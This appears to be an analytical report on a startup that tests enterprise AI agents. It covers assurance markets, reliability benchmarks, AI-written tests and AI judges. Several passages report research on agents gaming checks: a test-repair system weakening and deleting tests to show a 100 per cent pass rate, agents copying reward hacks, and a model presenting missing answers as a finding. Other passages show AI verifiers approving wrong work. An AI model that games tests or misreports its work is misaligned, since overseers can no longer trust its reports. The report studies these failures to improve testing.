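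The distinction matters more when outsiders such as regulators or insurers rely on the result, because they may suspect that a company eager to launch its agent will choose an easy test. Ramineni may want the checker to be independent only of the agent's supplier, which a second-party check can achieve. Requiring independence from the customer as well would be much stricter.

The British government has done a good deal of work on the stricter kind. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a plan for the market, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that the plan covers independent companies that check AI systems, but not companies' internal checks. DSIT found that the independent firms struggle to recruit skilled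 people and to keep up with advances in AI.

Buyers also have no easy way to tell a good assurer from a bad one. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reports in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that the government is considering three remedies. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, by wildandempty, summarises them as recognised credentials for individual assurers, certification of their methods, and accreditation of whole firms.

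In 2026 the government set up a consortium under BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to support a recognised AI assurance profession, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its chair, Emma McGuigan, told Computer Weekly that it would work on ethics, skills and the information that assurers need. The government has also created an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). These measures are still aimed at building a market, and nothing in the roadmap would oblige a manufacturer to have its billing agent audited.

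### What a certificate covers

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. A second, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against the first. National accreditation bodies in turn check the auditors, and the British one, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for certifiers in this field.

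A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is little evidence that any particular agent's answers are correct. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its agents, someone in charge of it and staff who keep records, but an agent might still refund $250 instead of $270. If Shamrock AI earned the certificate itself, customers would learn something about how it manages its own AI, but not whether its tests find faults.

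Under the general rules for certification bodies, a certifier may not also sell a client advice on the management system it certifies. Shamrock AI sells large companies detailed help with their systems, so if it wanted to issue such certificates, it would probably have to choose between advising and certifying any one client.

### Making the checker pay for mistakes

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to remove the checker's reasons to be lenient, whereas a performance guarantee gives the checker a reason to be strict, because it loses money if it approves something that fails.

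Armilla AI, a Toronto company, has sold such a guarantee. It assesses an AI product and offers a warranty on its performance, backed by the reinsurers Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, according to *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, a notice from the law firm Torys about Armilla's February 2024 funding round.

The guarantee changes the checker's incentive, as an example with invented numbers shows. A checker charges $30,000 to test a billing agent and promises to pay $500,000 if the agent gets fewer than 98 per cent of disputes right over the next year. If careful testing leaves a 2 per cent chance that an approved agent will fall short, the expected payout is $10,000, and the checker keeps $20,000 on average to cover its costs and profit. If it approves an agent with a 20 per cent chance of falling short, the expected payout is $100,000, and it loses $70,000 on average. Without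 the guarantee, it would keep the full $30,000 in both cases.

Reinsurance weakens the effect. If a reinsurer bears 90 per cent of each payout, the careless approval costs the checker only $10,000 on average. The checker is then $20,000 ahead again, before paying for the reinsurance. The reinsurer has most of the money at risk, so it has good reason to inspect the checker's methods or charge it more. A buyer should therefore ask how much of a payout the checker would bear itself.

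The guarantee also covers only what the contract measures. An agent could get 98 per cent of disputes right while making all its mistakes on the largest invoices. Somebody still has to decide which disputes it got right, and they need a trustworthy reference to do so.

Even so, guarantees may become more important as insurers take an interest. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* reports that insurers already consider assurance practices when deciding on cover. Shamrock AI has announced no guarantee and could hardly afford many, since ten payouts of $500,000 would use up its whole seed round.

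### The trouble with outside audits

The usual objection to outside audits is that they are slow. Certificates for management systems generally last three years, with a shorter audit each year, but a supplier can change the model behind an agent at any time.

In the example of the company with 10,000 billing disputes a month, the agent gets 1 per cent wrong. If the supplier updates the model just after the annual audit and the error rate rises to 3 per cent, the agent will make 200 extra mistakes a month, or 2,400 by the time the auditor returns. A checker who reviewed a random 500 disputes every month would expect to find about 15 errors instead of the usual 5, and would probably notice the change within a month or two.

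Outside auditors also seldom know a company's processes in detail. An auditor who visits for a week may not learn about unusual contracts unless the billing manager mentions them. Access to information is a known weakness of the assurance market. One of the roadmap's four immediate actions, listed in techUK's *One year on* (2026), was to map good practice in sharing information between assurers and the organisations they assess.

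Shamrock AI could cite both objections in its favour, since it proposes to stay connected to the customer's systems and learn how they work. But the longer it stays, the more it depends on that customer's goodwill. It would be sensible for Shamrock AI to do the daily checking and for an outside body to test Shamrock AI periodically. The outside body could, for example, plant known faults in a copy of the customer's system and count how many Shamrock AI finds. This would take far less time than auditing every process, and the outside body wouldn't need to know the business as well as the billing manager does.

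### What Shamrock AI would have to show

People who want the checks inside the business software would mainly ask whether Shamrock AI knows enough to contradict SAP. It would need permission to read the underlying records and the agent's activity logs directly, rather than rely on a Joule agent's account of them. It would have to get some of its expected results from outside SAP, using contracts, past invoices and the people who do the work. To match checks built into SAP, it would also need to deliver its verdict before a wrong credit goes out. If it ever sells through SAP, as Tricentis does, customers should know about the deal.

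People who want a body with no stake would set different conditions:

- Shamrock AI does not build, configure or repair the agents it judges.
- Its fee is the same whether the agent passes or fails.
- It publishes its criteria, and the customer cannot drop a test because the result is awkward.
- An outside body checks its methods and its record of missed faults.
- It can afford to lose any one customer.

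The last condition is hard for a young company to meet. If Shamrock AI reaches its target of about 15 customers and their contracts are similar in size, each will provide around 7 per cent of its revenue. With three customers, each would provide a third, and losing one of them because of a verdict could endanger the business.

For the next year or two, Shamrock AI's best claim is probably to be a second-party checker independent of the agents' suppliers. It could meet that standard without accreditation if it does not build or repair the agents and does not rely solely on SAP's own map for its facts.

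## Is distrust what keeps companies from handing work to AI agents?

A second-party check is worth paying for only if it changes what the customer does next. If the billing manager is holding back a sound agent because nobody has shown her that it works, Shamrock AI can sell her a check that shows it does. If the agent isn't good enough, she is right to distrust it, and an honest check will confirm that. Companies may also hold back for reasons no test can remove, such as cost, messy data, lack of access to the right systems, or slowness in changing how people work.

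### What companies do with the agents they have

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had put agents into use or on trial, and on a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in use or on trial. The study ran from April to November 2025.

These companies gave their agents limited autonomy. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, people set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. When asked about their top priority in development, 38 per cent of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability. Only 17 per cent chose compliance and 3 per cent chose governance.

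The teams said they deliberately restricted their agents to keep them reliable. This is a kind of distrust, but it comes from the people who know the agents best, and a certificate would be unlikely to change their minds.

Other answers support Shamrock AI's case. Seven of the 20 teams lacked adequate tests and relied on expert review while they built their own tests from scratch. Fifteen had no standard set of test tasks. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval, learned of the agent's mistakes only later, through consequences such as financial losses. A supplier with ready-made tests could save such teams months.

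The study's evidence on the rival explanations is patchier. Interviewees called running costs negligible next to the wages of the experts involved. Five teams had to limit their agents because of older systems and the security rules around them. The survey doesn't measure how much slow organisational change matters. It also provides little evidence about companies that never started, because it sampled people who build agents, many of them through the researchers' own networks. SAP was one of 13 corporate funders.

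### Why an average success rate misleads

The billing agent that is right 99 per cent of the time had an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 runs without a mistake. More generally, if an agent handles each dispute correctly with probability p, and the disputes are independent, its chance of getting k in a row right is p^k. At 95 per cent, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is only 36 per cent, so a clerk who gives such an agent 20 disputes every morning should expect at least one mistake on about two mornings in three.

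The same calculation applies to one long task if every step has to go right, but real agents rarely fit it exactly. An early error can spoil later steps, or the agent may notice and fix it. A model update can break hundreds of runs, so a company may see no trouble for months and then many failures at once.

The assumption fails in a more useful way when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two agents both get 95 per cent of disputes right. The first has a 5 per cent chance of failing at any dispute. The second fails only at disputes over returned goods, one of the company's 20 equally common kinds, and gets those wrong every time. Once the company discovers this, it can send returns to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. Testing the first agent reveals its error rate but not which credits will be wrong, so somebody has to review them all.

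How much a checker is worth therefore depends on which of the two agents a company has. Three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give an idea:

- Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, gave agents 100 everyday office tasks in simulated organisations, with three runs per task.
- *BizAgentBench* (2026) covers longer business tasks. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and breaks no protection rule.
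- *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses ServiceNow, software for handling internal requests in large companies. It has 33 types of task in ten versions each, with different records and values.

| Benchmark and agent | Success in single runs | All runs right, if independent | All runs right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra, 3 runs | 68.2% | 32% | 50.0% |
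| *BizAgentBench*, GPT-6 Sol, 3 runs | 61.3% | 23% | 40.0% |
| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Claude Opus 4.6, 10 versions | 78.7% | 9% | 40.6% |

In every row the agent did much better than it would have if its failures were independent, so they must cluster in particular tasks. That helps anyone who sells testing, because tests can find those clusters. But luck still affects many results. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50 per cent of the office tasks every time and 16 per cent never. It passed the remaining third or so only some of the time, so a single test run is weak evidence of how reliably it can do them.

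### What reliability research has measured

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and had each agent rate its own confidence.

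They used this to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency of outcomes, they doubled the share of runs that succeeded, subtracted one and squared the result. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five is perfectly consistent and also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

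Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the same request. Hospitals will word complaints about an invoice in different ways, so a tester should try many phrasings.

Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but they had not consistently improved at distinguishing their good answers from their bad ones, so a company can't count on a billing agent to flag the refunds it gets wrong. In customer service, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, though the newest models broke the rules least.

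The study included only 26 customer-service tasks. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the leaders, so the flat trend may have ended since. But the office results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the gap between sometimes and always succeeding has not closed.

### How well agents do office and ERP work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to hand its own work to agents. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The three researchers would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low,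 which caused 22 per cent of runs to return no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found the same result in a November round with newer models, where none of the six met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability, so a buyer can't treat a high rank there as proof that a model is ready to work alone. The work Epoch tested is more open-ended than billing, however, and the agents did better on clearly defined tasks.

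The office tasks from Barres and colleagues are closer to what Shamrock AI's customers do. The agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by another AI model. Across all the models, agents passed 92.8 per cent of the checks on technical matters, but only 69.7 per cent of those that depended on other people, such as whose approval the agent needed. In one task, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a television programming director, updated the schedule correctly but then offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. It did this in two runs out of three. A billing agent that issues a credit without the required approval makes the same kind of mistake.

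Fifty-four professionals worked the same days as the agents. The average agent scored higher than they did on everything except discretion, where it did no better, so a company that distrusts an agent should also consider how its clerks would score on the same tasks. The tasks are harder than a random sample of office work because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed. The corresponding author works at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models.

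There appears to be no public benchmark that uses SAP's own software. The nearest substitute is *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), which set agents 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, an open-source ERP system. Agents followed all the rules in 25.9 per cent of trials and found the best solution in 17.4 per cent. Those figures are already out of date because they average older models, some of them weak, but newer models may still make the same kind of mistake. When agents followed the rules, their decisions were nearly optimal, so most failures were broken rules, which a tester can define and look for.

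The Odoo trials also show how much access matters. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7 per cent of the tasks in at least one of five attempts when it worked through Odoo's programming interface, at $5.37 a task. Through a web browser it solved 44.3 per cent, at $76.88. If SAP's limits on outside agents push a customer towards the screen, the agent may become both worse and too expensive, and no amount of checking will help. (Agentic Labs, where Ivanov works, funded the research.)

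A success rate also doesn't show what state the records are in after a failure. *LegacyWorld*, a set of 28 tasks in older software, scores separately whether the agent finished and whether it left the records in an acceptable state. *LegacyWorld* (2026) argues that a run that fails safely may be preferable to one that reports success but leaves wrong data. A billing agent that stops and asks for help takes up a few minutes of the manager's time, while she may lose a customer if the agent credits the wrong hospital without alerting her.

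A good result in one setting also doesn't always carry over to another. In *ERPBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had six models run a simulated cereal manufacturer, first against fixed rivals and then against one another. The same model won in both settings on only 21 of 100 problems, compared with about 17 if winners were picked at random. The result supports Shamrock AI's premise that a customer needs evidence from its own business, although running a simulated company is very different from processing a real company's invoices.

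### Would better models make separate checks unnecessary?

If agents become dependable enough, the billing manager might come to treat them like a pocket calculator, which nobody hires an outside firm to check. Shamrock AI's product would then no longer be needed.

Models are improving quickly enough to take this seriously. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about half the time. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Ability was the limit there, and Epoch began automating the step once a model was good enough. It needed a test to know that, but its own staff did the testing, so it didn't need a separate supplier.

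One reply is that better models do not improve equally at everything. Barres and colleagues found that a model's general capability had a correlation of only 0.30 with its results on keeping confidences, against 0.87 for all the other checks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Letting a model reason for longer cut its failures to act by 30 per cent, but its failures to hold back by only 10 per cent. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a test of agents that work through screens, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of eleven models but the lowest rate of recovery from its own mistakes.

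The other reply is that companies give more capable agents bigger jobs, which are harder. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software and models from earlier this year, average scores fell from about 53 per cent on the simplest tasks to under 20 per cent on the longest. Errors in bigger jobs also cost more. Suppose each mistake costs the full amount at stake. If an agent gets 1 per cent of $270 credits wrong, the expected loss is $2.70 per credit, so a $10 check costs more than it could save. If a later model errs only 0.2 per cent of the time, but the company lets it settle contracts worth $50,000, the expected loss is $100 per contract, and a $10 check pays for itself even if it catches only one error in five.

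Better agents are also harder to test. A tester needs about 300 runs to be fairly sure of seeing a mistake if the agent's error rate is 1 per cent, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1 per cent.

I find the second reply stronger, but it protects only part of the market.

Checks on small, reversible tasks will probably lose their value as models improve, but checks on large commitments should stay valuable for longer. Shamrock AI says it is aiming at critical processes, which is the safer of the two markets.

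### How to tell whether checking is the limit

For most office work, agents' limited ability seems to be a bigger obstacle today than a lack of checking. The best agent in the *CoworkerBench* trials failed half of its tasks at least once in three attempts, so companies have good reason to hesitate to let such an agent work alone. A lack of checking is more likely to be the main obstacle in narrow, repetitive processes, where an agent may already succeed nearly every time without anyone having measured it.

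An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would recruit 40 companies that use the same billing agent and have a clerk approve every credit. They would give each of 20 companies, chosen at random, an independent report on how the agent performs in its own systems, and change nothing else. After six months, they would compare how many credits the agent issues without approval in each group, and how many of those are wrong.

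If the companies with reports drop many more approvals than the companies without them, and errors stay low, a lack of checking was holding them back. If most of the reports show the agent doing poorly, the agent was the problem. If the reports show it doing well but companies keep the same approvals, that would suggest the obstacle is cost, access or habit.

Shamrock AI could publish a rougher version using data from its own customers, showing how many agent decisions needed human approval before and after its tests. The AI model would have to stay the same throughout, because a better one could also lead a company to relax its approvals.

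## Can AI-run tests be relied on?

A company that drops an approval step because an agent tested well is trusting the test as well as the agent. There are no results from Shamrock AI's own testing agents, so the best evidence comes from research on similar methods, mostly on ordinary program code and databases, and that evidence is mixed.

### Where the right answer comes from

Every test compares what a system did with what it should have done. Testers call the source of the correct result a test oracle. A trustworthy oracle is often hard to find, which is known as the oracle problem. An AI model could write a thousand billing tests overnight, but if it assumes the system's current invoices are correct, the tests will pass even when the invoices are wrong.

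Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source programs, keeping only faults that the programs' own tests missed. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the program, 8 to 17 per cent of the tests were written to expect the faulty behaviour, so they passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. Only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent revealed the fault. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

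Ordinary test generators would do even worse, because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code. They would have thrown away the tests that revealed faults, which the researchers kept so they could count them. Between 83 and 91 per cent of the harmful tests still protected the same fault at the end of the project history the researchers followed.

Suppose a platform writes its tests by reading the new SAP system after the hospital's discount has gone missing. The expected invoice in those tests will be $5,400. When somebody restores the discount, the correct invoice of $5,130 will fail the test, and a hurried project team may undo the repair. The study's rates should not be applied directly to this case, because its faults were artificial and its set-up imitated a developer who accepts every test without reading it.

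In a migration, the tester can compare the new system with the old one, but the old one can be wrong too. Suppose the hospital is exempt from sales tax and ECC has charged it 8 per cent for years. Both systems produce an invoice of $5,130, the comparison passes, and the $380 overcharge carries over. If the team corrects the tax setting during the migration, the new invoice is $4,750 and the comparison flags the correction as a fault. Someone who knows the business still has to decide which differences are mistakes.

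Meta built a test generator around that last step. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a proposed change. The team told engineers what the software now did differently and asked whether they had intended it, rather than asking them to study the failed test. Of 41 such messages, 8 exposed real faults, 4 of them serious. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most.

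The generator also did better when it was given an AI model's guess at the purpose and risks of the engineer's change. With the guess, 6.4 per cent of tests revealed a difference in behaviour, against 2.5 per cent without it. A migration tester could copy the whole approach. For example, it could tell the billing manager that the hospital's invoice has gone from $5,130 to $5,400 and ask whether she expected that.

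### Faults found and false alarms

The best published detection rate here comes from *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 real bugs from the history of Python projects. Its tests caught 20 of them, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. But the model had been given a description of each bug and the patch that fixed it, and the people who wrote the older tests had neither. Vathana and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear without that help. The result is encouraging for stopping known faults from coming back, but it is much weaker evidence about finding unknown faults in a migration.

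In the wider study, the human and AI tests ran almost the same share of the code, about 85 and 88 per cent of lines respectively. A seller's figure for test coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many faults the tests will find.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports less favourable results for tests of AI-written code. Even when the test writer had inputs that triggered the fault and a written description of the intended behaviour, the tests caught at most about 30 per cent of faults. Detection rates for AI-generated tests range from under 5 per cent to 69 per cent, so no single figure describes them all. Much seems to depend on what the test writer already knows.

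Even a checker far better than most of these would raise plenty of false alarms. Suppose it examines 1,000 migrated invoices, of which 20 are wrong. It catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones:

- 18 of the 20 faults are caught and 2 get through.
- 49 of the 980 sound invoices are flagged by mistake.
- The billing manager receives 67 flags, of which 18, or 27 per cent, are real.

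That is slightly better than the 20 per cent that Meta's engineers experienced. At ten minutes a flag, she would need about 11 hours, which is a good use of her time compared with reading all 1,000 invoices. Her time is less well spent as the system improves. Once only 2 invoices in 1,000 are wrong, the same checker raises about 52 flags, about 50 of them false. By then she may have stopped reading them closely.

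### Tests that repair themselves

Ryan Yackel's warning that AI sometimes rewrites a test so that faulty code passes appeared in an article about Tricentis software, which SAP resells. Computer Weekly lists "self-healing tests" among that software's selling points. This feature is compatible with Yackel's warning because tests can need two different kinds of repair. If SAP moves a button, a test will fail just because it cannot find the button, and pointing the test to the new position does no harm. But changing the result that a test expects can hide the fault it was meant to find.

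*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that weakened one failing test and deleted another. The system chose what to test in a large business application, wrote the tests and repaired those that failed, without human help. Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from it. In one case, a test required a value to equal 5, and after several failed repairs the system changed the test to accept any value other than zero or nothing. In another, the system deleted a test that kept failing, and its final report then showed a 100 per cent pass rate.

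The first repair, applied to the hospital's order, would change "the invoice is $5,130" to "the invoice has a total", so an invoice for $5,400 would pass. Seven of the system's ten groups of tests eventually passed in full, but at least one did so because of the deletion. Lee's study covers one prototype, so it can't show how often commercial products do this.

AI repair can also be useful. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) is a larger study of 500 real cases from 15 Java projects in which tests had to change along with the software. In the study, models repaired tests better when they had the symptoms of the failure, the changes to the software and the surrounding code. In a migration, SAP's catalog of simplifications could supply some of this information, but only the project team knows which of the company's own rules it meant to change.

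Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks and any removal of a test. Shamrock AI could easily offer this safeguard. A customer could ask for a list of every expected result the platform had changed, with the name of the person who approved each change.

### Does a knowledge graph make agents more accurate?

Shamrock AI's reported knowledge graph could supply some of the missing right answers if it holds the facts a tester needs. Early evidence for such graphs was strong. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) had GPT-4 answer questions about an insurance database. The model got 16 per cent right when it queried the database directly and 54 per cent when it used a knowledge graph. All three researchers worked for data.world, which had a commercial interest in the result.

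Later models need less help to query databases accurately. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reran 11 of the insurance questions. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. This describes what a company's data means and uses fixed rules to turn questions into database queries. Direct querying was 64.5 per cent accurate, up from 32.7 per cent in their own 2023 test. Adding three tables that joined up related data raised its accuracy to 84 to 90 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 98 to 100 per cent for the semantic layer.

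The remaining gap is small and the test is tiny, but the two methods failed differently. A question that the semantic layer didn't cover produced an error message, which a tester would much prefer to the believable wrong number that direct querying could produce.

A far larger study, *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found no gain for the best models. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. A semantic layer written by an AI model raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, two models that tended to give up too early. Accuracy for the three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, barely changed, falling by 0.4 points.

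Although the description of the data was rarely wrong, strong agents sometimes relied on it instead of looking at the data. In the runs where they stopped looking, their accuracy fell from 68 to 31 per cent. An agent testing a migration could similarly see in the graph that the hospital has a 5 per cent discount and report that the discount works, without opening an invoice.

The tests' reliability also depends on how the map gets its facts. In *Living Context Graphs* (2026), an AI system explored a database and built its own description of it. On questions that depended on conventions not recorded in the database's structure, accuracy went from 13.0 to 13.7 per cent, or one more correct answer out of 146. Shamrock AI would face the same limit with settings such as the hospital's 60-day payment terms if the system didn't record the reason for them.

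Richer knowledge can make an AI's answers much better. In *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025), a full knowledge graph raised the share of correct or nearly correct answers from 9 to 48 per cent, as scored by an AI judge. But one component, a set of notes on the business domain, made the answers worse, perhaps because much of the notes' content was irrelevant to the question.

Two more results, from *OGDA* (2026), may be relevant to design. Its map of the data improved an agent's score by 16.6 points when the map controlled which data the agent could use, but by only 4.5 points when the agent could just consult it. Removing a component that checked the map against the actual data lowered the score by 6.4 points.

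These studies all scored answers to questions, and none counted the faults an agent found in a migration. They still suggest asking Shamrock AI how its graph is built and used. A graph could be very useful if agents must follow it, somebody has checked it, and it contains what the billing manager knows. A graph that software fills by reading SAP's settings would probably add little to a current top model.

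### When one AI model judges another

Some results can't be checked against an exact figure. For example, when a billing agent replies to a complaint from the hospital, a tester may want to know whether the reply deals with the complaint. The cheap way to check thousands of replies is to have another AI model judge them.

AI judges can be fairly accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. On one set of examples, each judge agreed with the reference choice 91 to 93 per cent of the time. On another set, about safety, the judges agreed with it 71 per cent of the time on average. The reference choices did not come from billing managers, so these figures don't show how often an AI judge would agree with a billing manager.

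Adding judges helps less than one might expect. The three models come from different companies, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues treat n judges with an average error correlation of ρ as carrying about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here ρ was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 3 / 2.12, or 1.4, independent judges. On the safety examples, their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the average judge alone.

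Earlier models showed the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. The errors of more accurate models were more alike.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, and in several cases it overrated those from its own provider the most. This bias can arise without favouritism, because a grader that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right.

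Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

A check can lose most of its benefit if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose a billing agent gets 5 per cent of disputes wrong and the checker misses 10 per cent of those errors. Then 0.5 per cent of all disputes end with an uncaught error, or 50 a month at a company that handles 10,000 disputes a month. If the checker shares the agent's weaknesses and misses 60 per cent of the errors, the figure rises to 3 per cent, or 300 a month. A test with randomly planted faults could still show the checker catching 90 per cent, because those faults may not resemble the mistakes that both models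 make.

Sourati and colleagues observed something close to this in some of their runs, where a verifier using the same model as the agents reviewed the work. Among the three strongest models, the verifier had approved 87 per cent of the answers that turned out to be wrong. That figure overstates the share of errors it missed, because it leaves out errors that the verifier caught and the agents then fixed. But approval from such a verifier is clearly weak evidence that an answer is right.

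This complicates the case for an independent company, because Shamrock AI could have no commercial tie to SAP and still run its checks on the same AI model that powers the agent under test. It has not disclosed which models it uses. Using a model from another provider is sensible but may not be enough, because Hossain and colleagues found that models' errors were about as similar across providers as within one.

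### Rejected work can still do harm

Having several agents work on the same tests creates another risk, even if the checker's verdicts are right. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see one another's work. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking its instructions. The honest choices were to submit correct code that failed the test or to report the fault.

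Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent cheated in teams once the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid then put an AI reviewer in charge of acceptance, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Rejection may discourage copying, but later agents can still see in the record how to cheat.

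The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped, and in one experiment a message in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so nobody knows how often agents testing invoices would cheat in this way.

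As a precaution, a testing platform could still keep rejected work out of the memory its agents share, although Vaid did not test whether that stops the spread. Vaid also suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For Shamrock AI, that would mean hiding some test cases from both its own agents and the agents it is judging.

### Which checks need judgement

Most of these problems are smaller when a check has an exact answer. An ordinary program can add up two ledgers and compare the totals. It will do so the same way every time, and it won't share a language model's blind spots. The hospital's billing gives examples of both kinds:

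| Question | Kind of check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same orders produce the same revenue in both ledgers? | Exact | The old figure may be wrong |
| Does every credit above $200 have an approval on file? | Exact | Somebody may have approved it without looking |
| Did the company mean to end the discount? | Judgement | The checker may not know what managers decided |
| Is the hospital's email about the price or the delivery? | Judgement | The checker may misread it just as the agent did |

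Some checks can move from the second kind to the first. An AI model could read the hospital's contract and propose that the discount is 5 per cent, and the billing manager could confirm it once. A simple program can then calculate $5,130 for every such order. The manager has to check the discount carefully, because this is her one chance to notice a misreading before the error spreads to every invoice.

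Shamrock AI's reported product seems to use both exact checks and checks that need judgement. Its data checks in a migration should be largely exact, since they compare records in two systems. Choosing what to test, filling the graph and deciding which differences matter require judgement. Checking an agent that handles disputes would require more judgement.

The evidence is stronger for Shamrock AI's migration work than for its checking of agents. But exact checks, such as comparing two ledgers, are also the easiest for a rival to copy because they need little AI. Judgement-based checks would set the company apart if they worked, and it most needs to publish results for those.

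## Can $5 million and the SAP deadline carry the business?

For now, Shamrock AI probably has to fund the rest of its plans with revenue from migration checks. Nallapati told Business Standard that he wants about 15 customers by the end of 2027, all "at the Fortune 500 scale". Contracts start at around $200,000 a year and can go above $2 million.

### What 15 customers would bring in

Fifteen contracts at the bottom of that range would be worth $3 million a year, and fifteen at $2 million each would be worth $30 million. The first result would be a promising start, while the second would be extraordinary for a company in its second year. Nallapati gave no average price, so the number of customers alone says little about revenue:

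| Customers | At $200,000 each | At $500,000 each | At $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| 15 | $3 million | $7.5 million | $30 million |

If Shamrock AI spreads its $5 million over 24 months and earns nothing, it can spend about $208,000 a month, or $2.5 million a year. Thirteen customers at the lowest price would cover that, as would five at $500,000. Hitting the target would therefore make the company self-supporting even with small contracts, but only if it could serve 15 customers without spending more, which it almost certainly couldn't.

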